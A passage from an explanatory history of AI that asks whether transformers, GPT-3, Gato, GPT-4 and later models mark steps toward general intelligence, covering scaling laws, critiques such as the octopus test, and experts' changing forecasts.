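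The design suits text prediction even better. If the network predicts each word using only the words before it, a passage of 1,000 words provides about 1,000 prediction exercises, and the hardware can work on all of them at once. This made it practical to train very large networks on a substantial part of the web.

Vaswani and colleagues presented the transformer as a translation method, also tested it on parsing English grammar, and planned to try it on images, audio and video. They didn't mention general intelligence, and a reader in 2017 had little reason to bring it up. The transformer became a milestone, and a likely step toward AGI in the component sense, only as later, more general systems kept using it.

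### GPT-2 and GPT-3

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and repeats. OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019), a transformer with 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next token in 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion weights and was trained on 570 gigabytes.

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labeled examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, instead put a few examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues. They called this in-context learning. The weights stay the same, so changing the prompt is enough to switch the model to another task. DQN could not switch tasks this way, a limitation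 that Lake and colleagues had criticized in their Frostbite paper.

One of the tests, LAMBADA, measures whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that only one word is missing, so after "a ball, a glove, and a", an ordinary language model may predict "new", which is good English but the wrong answer. Brown and colleagues therefore began the prompt with solved examples. In one, Alice is friends with Bob and goes to visit her friend, followed by a blank, an arrow and the answer "Bob". The prompt ended with an unsolved case in the same format, such as George buying a ball, a glove and a blank, followed by an arrow. The examples show that the answer is a single word, presumably "bat" here.

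With such prompts GPT-3 got 86.4 percent of LAMBADA right. Its results elsewhere were uneven, as these accuracy figures show.

| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| HellaSwag (most sensible ending) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
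| Natural Questions (detailed facts) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

People score 95.6 percent on HellaSwag. Unlike GPT-3, the earlier systems were fine-tuned on some of these tests, and the best ones on the two knowledge tests could also look things up. OpenAI had tried to remove the test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues judged that this had minimal effect on most scores, including the one on LAMBADA, where a significant minority of the test had leaked.

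GPT-2 had scored only 4 percent on Natural Questions, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes it as mostly unable to pick up tasks from a few examples. Size seems to have made the difference, since GPT-3 had nearly the same design. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the prompt or only recognized one it had seen in training. Sewon Min and colleagues tested this in 2022 by replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones. Across twelve models, including GPT-3, performance on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. On those tasks, the examples apparently helped mainly by showing what kind of question and answer to expect.

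### A formula for getting better

A few months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured how prediction improves with size. Their measure, the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. When data and training time are plentiful, they found that

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

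where N is the number of weights, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. For a network of GPT-2's size the formula gives about 2.30, and for one of GPT-3's size about 1.60. In more familiar terms, the probability that the network typically gives to the correct next token rises from about 10 percent to about 20 percent. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights.

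These improvements were small for the money, but they were predictable, which was new. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted the formula to networks of up to 1.5 billion weights. GPT-3 and its smaller versions followed the related trend for computation over another factor of 100, with only slight deviations. Before paying to build a model, a company could now estimate roughly how much better it would predict text.

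The formula had no theory behind it, however, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the reason for its shape unclear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local descriptions rather than universal theorems. Kaplan and colleagues expected their formula to break down at or before roughly a trillion weights.

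Their advice to put most of any extra computation into larger networks, with only a little more data, also turned out to be wrong. DeepMind researchers trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, and was trained on four times as much data with the same amount of computation. It beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the earlier error to extrapolation from the early part of training runs. The DeepMind results led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per weight, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than 2.

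The loss measures how well a model predicts text. It resembles the quantitative scale of progress that Roitblat said the field lacked, but a falling loss doesn't by itself establish growing generality. A model can lower its average loss by getting better at names, idioms and formatting without reasoning any better. It can also get much better at reasoning without visibly lowering the average. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on several steps of reasoning, and a model raises its probability for those tokens from 1 to 90 percent. The average loss falls by ln(90)/10,000, or 0.00045. Kaplan and colleagues found that restarting training from different random numbers changes the loss by about 0.02, more than forty times as much.

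"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) cautioned that smooth improvements in loss might hide apparently qualitative changes in ability, and that it was still necessary to check whether lower loss meant better performance on real language tasks. GPT-3 in effect provided that check. Its accuracy, averaged over 42 benchmarks, rose with model size, which is much better evidence of generality than the loss, although all 42 benchmarks tested only text.

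### The case for scale

The claim that larger language models would lead to AGI became known as the scaling hypothesis. The writer Gwern Branwen gave it its best-known statement in a 2020 essay of that name. Put together with the arguments of others, it comes down to three premises:

1. To predict text very well, a network has to acquire the abilities people used in writing it.
2. Prediction keeps improving as networks grow.
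3. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so the improvement can continue until it produces general intelligence.

The unfinished sentence "38 plus 45 is" illustrates the idea that prediction requires ability. A model that has learned only that a number comes next has to spread its probability over many numbers, while a model that can add can put nearly all of it on 83. Once a network has learned simple regularities, such as spelling and grammar, it can reduce its loss further only by learning facts, arithmetic and what people in stories are likely to do. The philosopher David Chalmers drew a similar conclusion in his contribution to *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a collection of short essays from July 2020. He thought that GPT-3 showed hints of general intelligence, and that it suggested a mindless route to AGI, because analyzing the statistics of language really well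 takes some general abilities. This is a claim in the evidence sense. But Chalmers also expected "many principled limitations on what language models can do" (quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes), for example in perception and action, and he suggested connecting the models to other mechanisms.

However, training rewards whatever lowers the loss, and a shortcut may lower it as much as a real ability would. The question-answering systems that failed when Jia and Liang added one irrelevant sentence had done well on their original test. So the premise is plausible for a perfect predictor but uncertain for any real one.

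GPT-3's results in 2020 contradicted skeptics who doubted that scaling would keep improving language models. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had noticed that doubling the size of a leading model, to 17 billion weights, added only 1.5 points on the LAMBADA benchmark. They argued that enlarging hardware and data by orders of magnitude was not the way forward. GPT-3 then gained 8 points on the same benchmark without examples in its prompt and 18 with them. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several workshop participants expected the trend to continue far beyond GPT-3. Gary Marcus replied in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (2022) that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law could, rather than laws like gravity. He was right that they were only observed regularities, but his argument did not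 indicate when they would fail.

The premise about computation comes from Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first but later holds it back. Others then succeed by applying more computation to search and learning, as happened in chess and Go. Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected, much as Marcus had about AlphaGo Zero, that the successes relied more on human ideas, such as convolution, than Sutton implied. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how widely the lesson applies, since success on problems suited to search and learning doesn't show which other problems are like them.

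Language models may not even be an example of the lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also learn from what people have written. Sutton made this point himself in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he argued for systems that learn from their own experience.

The argument is weakest in its final words, "until it produces general intelligence". Nobody in 2020 could say what loss would correspond to AGI, or whether any loss would. A person could accept steady improvement and cheap computation and still think the curve would flatten out once models imitated web pages very well.

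### The octopus, the parrot and the grape juice

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that no amount of text alone would be enough for a system to learn meaning. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at spotting patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, but when A reports a bear attack and asks what to do with a couple of sticks, it can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

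They reasoned that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Text contains only the words, and they argued that nobody can learn a relation from one side of it, so a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. If general intelligence requires understanding, a text-only model can't be generally intelligent, however large it gets.

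In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill challenged Bender and Koller's account of meaning, arguing that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Much of the meaning of "aunt", for example, comes from its connections with "sister", "mother" and "child", and text contains many such connections. William Merrill and colleagues had examined in 2021 whether a learner could recover meaning from the assertions in text, such as a line of computer code stating that two expressions are equal. They proved that a learner can work out enough from assertions to behave as if it understood, provided each expression means the same thing wherever it occurs. When meaning depends on context, as with variables in a program, the task can become impossible for any algorithm. Meaning in real languages constantly depends on context, so Bender and Koller's conclusion survives in a weaker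 form, as a worry about some kinds of meaning but not all.

The bear is a less convincing example, because a model trained on the web has read a great deal about bears, while the octopus has only two people's chat to go on. Bender and Koller reported that GPT-2 gave a useless reply to the call for help. Branwen tried it on GPT-3 the same year and got some sensible advice. This shows that a model could respond usefully without the connection between words and the world that Bender and Koller said was missing, though not that GPT-3 understood anything. In a 2022 survey, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a text-only model could ever understand language. Bender and Koller also accepted that other data, such as images, could supply some of the missing connection, so their argument never ruled out language models as a component of AGI.

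Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues later called a language model a "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper largely about the costs and biases of large models. They argued that it stitches together word sequences from its training text according to probability, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning because people can't help looking for a mind behind fluent language. That tendency is a good reason to distrust impressive samples, but their description of the mechanism fits some results badly. GPT-3 solved about 80 percent of three-digit additions, and when OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of these problems, it found only 17. So GPT-3 wasn't just copying the answers. But it hadn't fully learned to add, since it solved only about a quarter of four-digit additions and some of its mistakes came from failing to carry a 1.

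In August 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 by having it continue short stories that required common sense about objects, people and time. In one, you pour yourself some cranberry juice, absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, can't smell anything because of a cold, and are very thirsty. In GPT-3's continuation, you drink it and are now dead. In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to cut up the door with a table saw. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words go together but had no usable understanding of the world.

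They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers among 157 such stories. They said the sample was not representative, because they had chosen hard cases and dropped those that a game running on GPT-3 had handled well, so the figures don't measure how often GPT-3 failed in general. Branwen objected that a bad answer may also reflect a bad prompt. A story about a mysterious drink and a head cold resembles fiction in which someone gets poisoned, and GPT-3 continued it in that style. He argued that GPT-3's answers can show that it has an ability but not that it lacks one. This is fair, although if every failure can be blamed on the prompt, no failure can count as evidence against the ability. If a person reasoned well only when the question was phrased just right, we would doubt how general the reasoning was.

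Others rejected the idea that GPT-3 might be a step toward AGI. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti tested it on mathematics, semantics and ethics, and called any interpretation of it as the beginning of general AI "merely uninformed science fiction". Blunt's *Imitating Imitation* quotes that verdict and argues that all three tests had significant flaws. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, questioned the goal of AGI itself. He thought that only someone who regards intelligence as an all-powerful elixir would care whether the best self-driving car would also make a good babysitter. On his view, it makes no sense to ask how close any of these systems has come to AGI. Chalmers, by contrast, remained impressed by the breadth of the GPT systems, and in WashU's *Q&A* he described them as "suddenly good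 at so many things".

### Gato

GPT-3 worked only with text, so it left open whether the same approach could extend to seeing and acting. DeepMind tried this in May 2022 with Gato, a single transformer that could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained it on 604 tasks and described it in *A Generalist Agent* (2022).

They did this by turning everything into one sequence of tokens. Text became numbers below 32,000, one for each word or piece of a word. They split images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A button press was already a whole number. For continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint, they divided the range into 1,024 steps and used the step's number. A game became a sequence containing the tokens for a screen, a separator, the tokens for the player's action, then the next screen. Gato learned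 to predict the text and the actions, just as GPT-3 learned to predict words. To play, it predicts an action, the console carries it out, and the new screen is added to the sequence.

Gato learned most of these tasks by imitating recordings of other programs, usually reinforcement-learning agents that each specialized in one task. On a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is the specialist's performance, it scored above 50 on more than 450 of the tasks. It equaled or beat the average human at 23 Atari games. Its conversation was often superficial or wrong, and in one caption for a picture of a baseball game, it mistakenly described a man throwing the ball at the pitcher.

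Gato had only 1.2 billion weights, fewer than GPT-2, because it had to run fast enough to control a robot. Nando de Freitas, who oversaw the project, thought it could be scaled up. He wrote "The Game is Over!" on Twitter in reply to an article that doubted Gato was a path to AGI. He said that it was now all about scale, meaning models that were bigger, safer, faster and more efficient, with better memory and more kinds of data, and that solving those problems would lead to AGI. But he answered "Far still" when another researcher asked how far Gato was from passing a Turing test.

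Marcus answered that de Freitas was betting everything on scale even though larger models kept making the same kinds of mistakes, and he pointed to Gato's captions as examples. Yann LeCun, who was developing his own case against language models, said that machines still couldn't learn how the world works the way babies do. The AI researcher Mike Cook told TechCrunch that controlling a robot and writing text sound very different to us, but that for a network like Gato they differ about as much as English and computer code do, and GPT-3 already handled both. Gato had training data for each of its tasks. Cook said it couldn't easily learn another fifty, or make a cup of tea, though an outsider might assume it could.

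Reed and colleagues had tested this question of transfer, or whether learning one task helps with another. They kept four tasks out of the training data, then trained a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared it with an identical network that had no earlier training.

| New task | After training on all the other data | After training on text and images only |
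|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright | best result | no benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | best result, by less | worse than no earlier training |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | no better than earlier training in that world alone | some benefit |
| Boxing on the Atari | worse than no earlier training | worse than no earlier training |

Training on other control tasks helped with the pole and the robot arm, but in Boxing, a network trained on dozens of other Atari games did worse than one with no prior training. Training on text and images helped only with the apples, perhaps because that world looks fairly natural. Reed and colleagues had hoped that language would link different bodies and tasks and so make new combinations of skills possible, but these results offer little support for that.

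Gato's best example of transfer came from a test on a real robot. In all of its earlier stacking data, a red block went on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60 percent of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. This is impressive, but the two tasks are fairly similar.

Gato also lacked GPT-3's most striking ability, which was to learn a new task from demonstrations in the prompt, without further training. Such demonstrations did not significantly improve Gato's performance. Reed and colleagues attributed this to its short memory of 1,024 tokens, of which a single image could take up more than a hundred. They may be right, and short memory is one of the problems that de Freitas expected engineers to solve. Reed and colleagues also showed that performance rose steadily across three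 sizes of network, but they measured this on tasks Gato had trained on. A network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human at 44 games, compared with Gato's 23, so at that size, training on a wider range of tasks made Gato worse at Atari.

Gato came closer to AGI than any earlier system if closeness is measured by how many different tasks one set of weights can perform, but it made almost no progress in how readily a system learns something new. DeepMind's next system of this kind, *RoboCat* (2023), controlled only robot arms. It trained on 240 tasks and learned 13 more through fine-tuning, using 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each new real-world task.

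## GPT-4 and the first claims of general intelligence, 2022 to 2024

Few people outside AI research heard about Gato. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million users within two months. It ran on a transformer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, which succeeded GPT-3 and kept the same basic design. Much of the difference users noticed came from a second round of training, after the model had learned to predict text.

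### Training on human preferences

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a prompt, which is often not what the user wanted. When OpenAI prompted GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it generated more requests of the same kind, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old. This was a reasonable prediction, because such a line on a web page might well be part of a list.

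Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published a remedy in 2022. Hired workers wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the model trained on these. It then produced several answers to each of many prompts, and the workers ranked them. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r, so that for any two answers A and B

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

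If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. Finally, the language model wrote answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to raise their scores. A penalty kept the model close to the original, because otherwise it tends to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

The workers preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to answers from GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many. The smaller model is very unlikely to have known more than GPT-3, so preference training seems mostly to have made existing abilities easier to use. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) note in *Embers of Autoregression* that text-prediction training lasts much longer than this later training, and conjecture that it does more to shape a model's basic nature.

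ChatGPT changed the debate mainly by letting more people take part. They could question it in ordinary sentences, and many published what they found. Gwern Branwen had defended GPT-3 by blaming bad answers on bad prompts, and that defense lost some of its force when prompts no longer needed special wording. But as Emily Bender had warned, people are most inclined to imagine a mind behind fluent text when it comes in conversation.

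Preference training is arguably a step in the component sense, since OpenAI and its main competitors kept using versions of it. In the evidence sense, ChatGPT should have meant little to anyone who had followed GPT-3 closely, because most of its abilities weren't new.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. But, as Marcus complained, the company didn't reveal the model's size, design or training data.

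Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had been trying an early version of GPT-4 since 2022. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published a 155-page paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Following a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994, they defined intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. They concluded that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

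A New York Times report, republished by the Khaleej Times, describes several of the tasks. In one, the researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. Its answer was to arrange the eggs in three rows on the book and lay the laptop on top, making a flat platform for the bottle and nail. Fox Business, in *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*, quotes the less impressive end of the answer, in which the nail's sharp tip is supposed to keep it from rolling off the bottle.

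GPT-4 also wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and drew a unicorn by writing a program in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The researchers deleted the lines that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the picture back into a unicorn, which it did. To do this, it had to work out from the code which shape was the head. The version they tested could read only text, so the result is evidence against the view that text alone teaches a model nothing about what words refer to.

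Bubeck and colleagues also reported failures. When GPT-4 had to immediately give the value of expressions such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, with four random single digits, it got only 58 percent right. When they asked it to write out the intermediate steps first, it was right every time, even with numbers up to 40. The researchers pointed out that a language model cannot revise tokens it has already produced, so it does badly when the start of an answer depends on something it has yet to work out. They also listed long-term memory and continual learning among the missing abilities. GPT-4's weights don't change while people use it, so it fell well short of the definition's last item, learning from experience.

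Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Times that the paper was an example of companies turning research papers into publicity. He pointed out that its introduction describes the approach as subjective and informal. Marcus asked whether a calculator might also be an early, incomplete AGI, since the phrase is so open to interpretation. But a calculator does only one kind of task, so a scale that measures breadth would easily distinguish it from GPT-4. Bubeck and colleagues would have had a stronger case if they had stated such a scale and tested GPT-4 against it.

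The harder objection to answer was that nobody else could repeat the experiments. Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 from before OpenAI trained it to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and said the public version was less powerful. Bubeck told an audience at MIT that the model's unicorn drawings got worse as OpenAI trained it for safety. Marcus added that without access to the training data, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4 had reasoned its way to an answer or been trained on something like it. His colleague Ernest Davis said OpenAI had also begun adding users' experiments to its training data, so even a new puzzle might soon be included.

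### Old questions and new ones

Users soon found that GPT-4 could solve puzzles that GPT-3 had failed when Marcus and Davis tested it. By then the puzzles had been on the web for years, so GPT-4 might have seen them in training, a problem researchers call contamination. One user reworded a couple of them and got equally good answers, but that is a tiny test. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the same doubt applied to the exam results.

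In March 2023, the programmer Horace He tested GPT-4 on twenty easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Ten were from before 2021 and ten were recent, all with the same difficulty rating. GPT-4's training text mostly ended in September 2021. It solved all ten of the old problems and none of the new ones. If age had made no difference, the chance that all ten solved problems would be the old ones was less than 1 in 180,000. GPT-4 had probably seen the old problems or their solutions, so its score on them was weak evidence of how well it could program.

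Contamination doesn't explain every high score, though. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new arithmetic word problems to match the style and difficulty of a popular grade-school math benchmark. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models, including GPT-4, did about equally well on both sets.

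Later models also did much better at programming contests. OpenAI estimated in September 2024 that its model o1 would outrank 89 percent of human contestants on Codeforces, compared with 11 percent for GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. He's result was good evidence about GPT-4, but it did not show a limit on language models in general.

### Embers of autoregression

McCoy and colleagues looked for a different kind of weakness. Their title refers to autoregression, which means predicting each word from the ones before it. They reasoned that a system is shaped by the problem it developed to solve, much as people still get back pain because their skeleton evolved for walking on four legs. Since a language model developed to produce probable text, they expected it to do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

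"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. Anyone who knows the rule can decode probable and improbable sentences equally well. GPT-4's accuracy was 51 percent when the decoded message was a probable sequence of words and 13 percent when it was improbable. The other results followed the same pattern.

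| GPT-4's task | Common or probable case | Rare or improbable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher, by probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words, by probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, by how common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a cipher, by probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the task was. The cipher that shifts letters by 13 places appears on the web over 100 times as often as the one that shifts them by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message in the common cipher as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but decoded the same message in the rarer one as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it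 answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks likely to cause errors, so these percentages don't measure GPT-4's usual accuracy. A system that only recombined familiar phrases could hardly reverse an improbable list of words 53 percent of the time, as GPT-4 did. But a program that followed the rule for reversing a list would do it equally well with any words. GPT-4 seems to have followed such rules partially, making errors because it was also influenced by how probable the answer was. This would count heavily against GPT-4 under a definition of AGI that requires reliability on unfamiliar problems, but less under one that requires only breadth.

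In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable. It was about twice as accurate on probable messages as on improbable ones, while GPT-4 had been about four times as accurate.

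With o1, the gap in accuracy between common and rare versions of a task almost disappeared. It scored 100 percent at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 percent at forming them from the second letters. The team suspected that the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also produced far more hidden reasoning for acronyms from second letters than for those from first letters. Probability still affected o1, but some of the effect now appeared in the length of its reasoning instead of its accuracy. Companies have since released much stronger models, and the remaining gaps in accuracy may well be smaller now.

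### "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here"

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a former research director there, claimed in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that machines had already reached AGI. They predicted that people would one day recognize models such as ChatGPT as the first examples of it, just as they now recognize ENIAC, built in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft had claimed only an incomplete version of AGI.

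Agüera y Arcas and Norvig began their argument with the breadth of the new models, which covered nearly any topic, performed many kinds of task, worked with images and sound as well as text, and used dozens of languages. Most importantly, a user could teach a model a new task in the prompt. Even Gato was narrow by this standard, because engineers had chosen its tasks in advance. The two writers thought the new models could competently perform almost any information task that people can do, provided that the task can be posed and answered in words and has a measurable result.

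In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), Marcus and Ernest Davis replied that this was obviously false. They pointed out that language models couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could have excluded some of the other examples, such as cross-examining a hostile witness, as hard to measure. But multiplication meets all of their conditions, and Marcus and Davis noted that Marcus's nine-year-old was better at it.

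Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases. They argued that the models could still count as AGI, just as ENIAC counted as a computer despite being slow, and that a machine without any flaws would be a superintelligence. Marcus and Davis objected that this lowered the bar. Marcus had earlier drawn up criteria for AGI that included reliability, in consultation with Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who had brought the term into use. When Marcus and Davis asked Legg about the new article, he agreed that it lowered the bar, although he was generally more optimistic about AI than they were.

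Another problem with the comparison to ENIAC is that general intelligence lacks the kind of exact definition that computer scientists have for a general-purpose computer. A computer is general-purpose if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Once a machine meets that definition, later ones can only be faster, larger or more convenient. Without a comparable definition of general intelligence, nobody could know in 2023 whether the models' remaining faults were matters of speed and size or signs that something essential was missing.

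The article also said that existing models had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. Marcus and Davis answered that we can't know which parts matter most until someone builds AGI. They suspected that it would need to plan using a detailed, lasting model of the world, which language models did poorly. They also observed that graphics chips proved useful far beyond video games without being intelligent. But they accepted that some prerequisites of AGI might already exist. The two sides were closer than the titles of their pieces suggest on whether language models were a step toward AGI in the sense of supplying a component of it.

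Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also argued that a system should qualify by passing a good test, however it is built. They rejected the view of Noam Chomsky and others that language models have built-in defects, in part because neural networks can learn to approximate any function a computer can calculate. Adnan Darwiche had called this result old news in 2018. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Their argument about tests is more persuasive, but it depends on having tests that measure what we care about. They conceded that a model could pass a law exam without being qualified as a lawyer, and McCoy and colleagues argued that tests designed for people miss weaknesses peculiar to language models.

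They also offered four reasons why people were reluctant to acknowledge AGI: doubts about measurement, commitment to rival theories, a wish to keep human beings special, and worry about the economic effects. Some critics probably had such motives, but Legg, who led AGI research at Google's own DeepMind, did not accept the claim either. In *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2023 podcast episode about the article, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna called the article a maze of hype and moving goalposts. Agüera y Arcas has not changed his position. According to Poggio Lab, which interviewed him about his 2025 book, he considers language models real intelligence and not an imitation of it.

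### Who changed their mind

In late 2023, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI (2023)* cited experts who saw sparks of AGI in the latest models, others who expected AI to broadly outperform people within about a decade, and others who thought AGI had arrived. By then, three well-known researchers had moved noticeably toward such views.

Geoffrey Hinton had long been confident in deep learning but unsure how soon it would succeed. In a 2020 interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*, he said that deep learning would be able to do everything, but only after quite a few conceptual breakthroughs. He believed that making networks more like the brain would improve them. Time (2023) reports that he had a "slow eureka moment" in February 2023, when he realized that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain, only smaller. He told CBS that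 his thinking that month had led him to shorten his forecast for general-purpose AI from 20–50 years to perhaps 20 years or less.

Hinton gave fairly specific reasons. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter than humans*, reports his estimate that the network behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a human brain. He said GPT-4 nonetheless knew hundreds of times more than any one person, so perhaps it had a better learning algorithm. He also thought a trained model could learn new things quickly, as a physicist can with a new experimental result. Identical copies of a model can also share what they learn. Sara Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, quotes him contrasting this with people, who need a long and painful process to teach each other quantum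 mechanics.

These reasons vary in strength. GPT-4 learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its knowledge may reflect the amount of data more than the quality of its algorithm. Sewon Min's experiments with random answers suggest that some of what looks like quick learning is the model recognizing a familiar kind of task. The point about copies is correct, but it would also apply to copies of DeepMind's Atari agent. It is a reason to expect digital intelligence to be powerful once it exists, but little evidence of how close we are to building it.

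In May 2023, according to Fortune (2023), Hinton said chatbots did not yet seem more intelligent than people but might be soon. He thought GPT-4 could do only simple reasoning but was improving quickly. He had accepted GPT-4 as a step toward AGI in the closeness sense and, above all, in the evidence sense, but he did not claim that AGI had arrived.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust, according to Time. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he said that he probably wouldn't have signed it a year earlier, and that an "unexpected acceleration" had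 changed his opinion. He told WNYC Studios that he was surprised by how quickly ability rose from ChatGPT to GPT-4.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote that he had expected human-level AI to take decades to centuries, but now gave it 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. This is a very clear case of the evidence sense. It also shows that an expert who knows how a transformer works can still be surprised by what a large one can do.

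In 2022, Douglas Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" after asking it nonsensical questions. In an interview a year later, he said that he had once expected machines to need hundreds of years to approach the human mind, and that his whole system of beliefs was collapsing. Part of him now expected it to take 5 years, part expected 20, and part had no idea. He thought GPT-4 still made too many mistakes to be more intelligent than people, but that its successors might be very soon.

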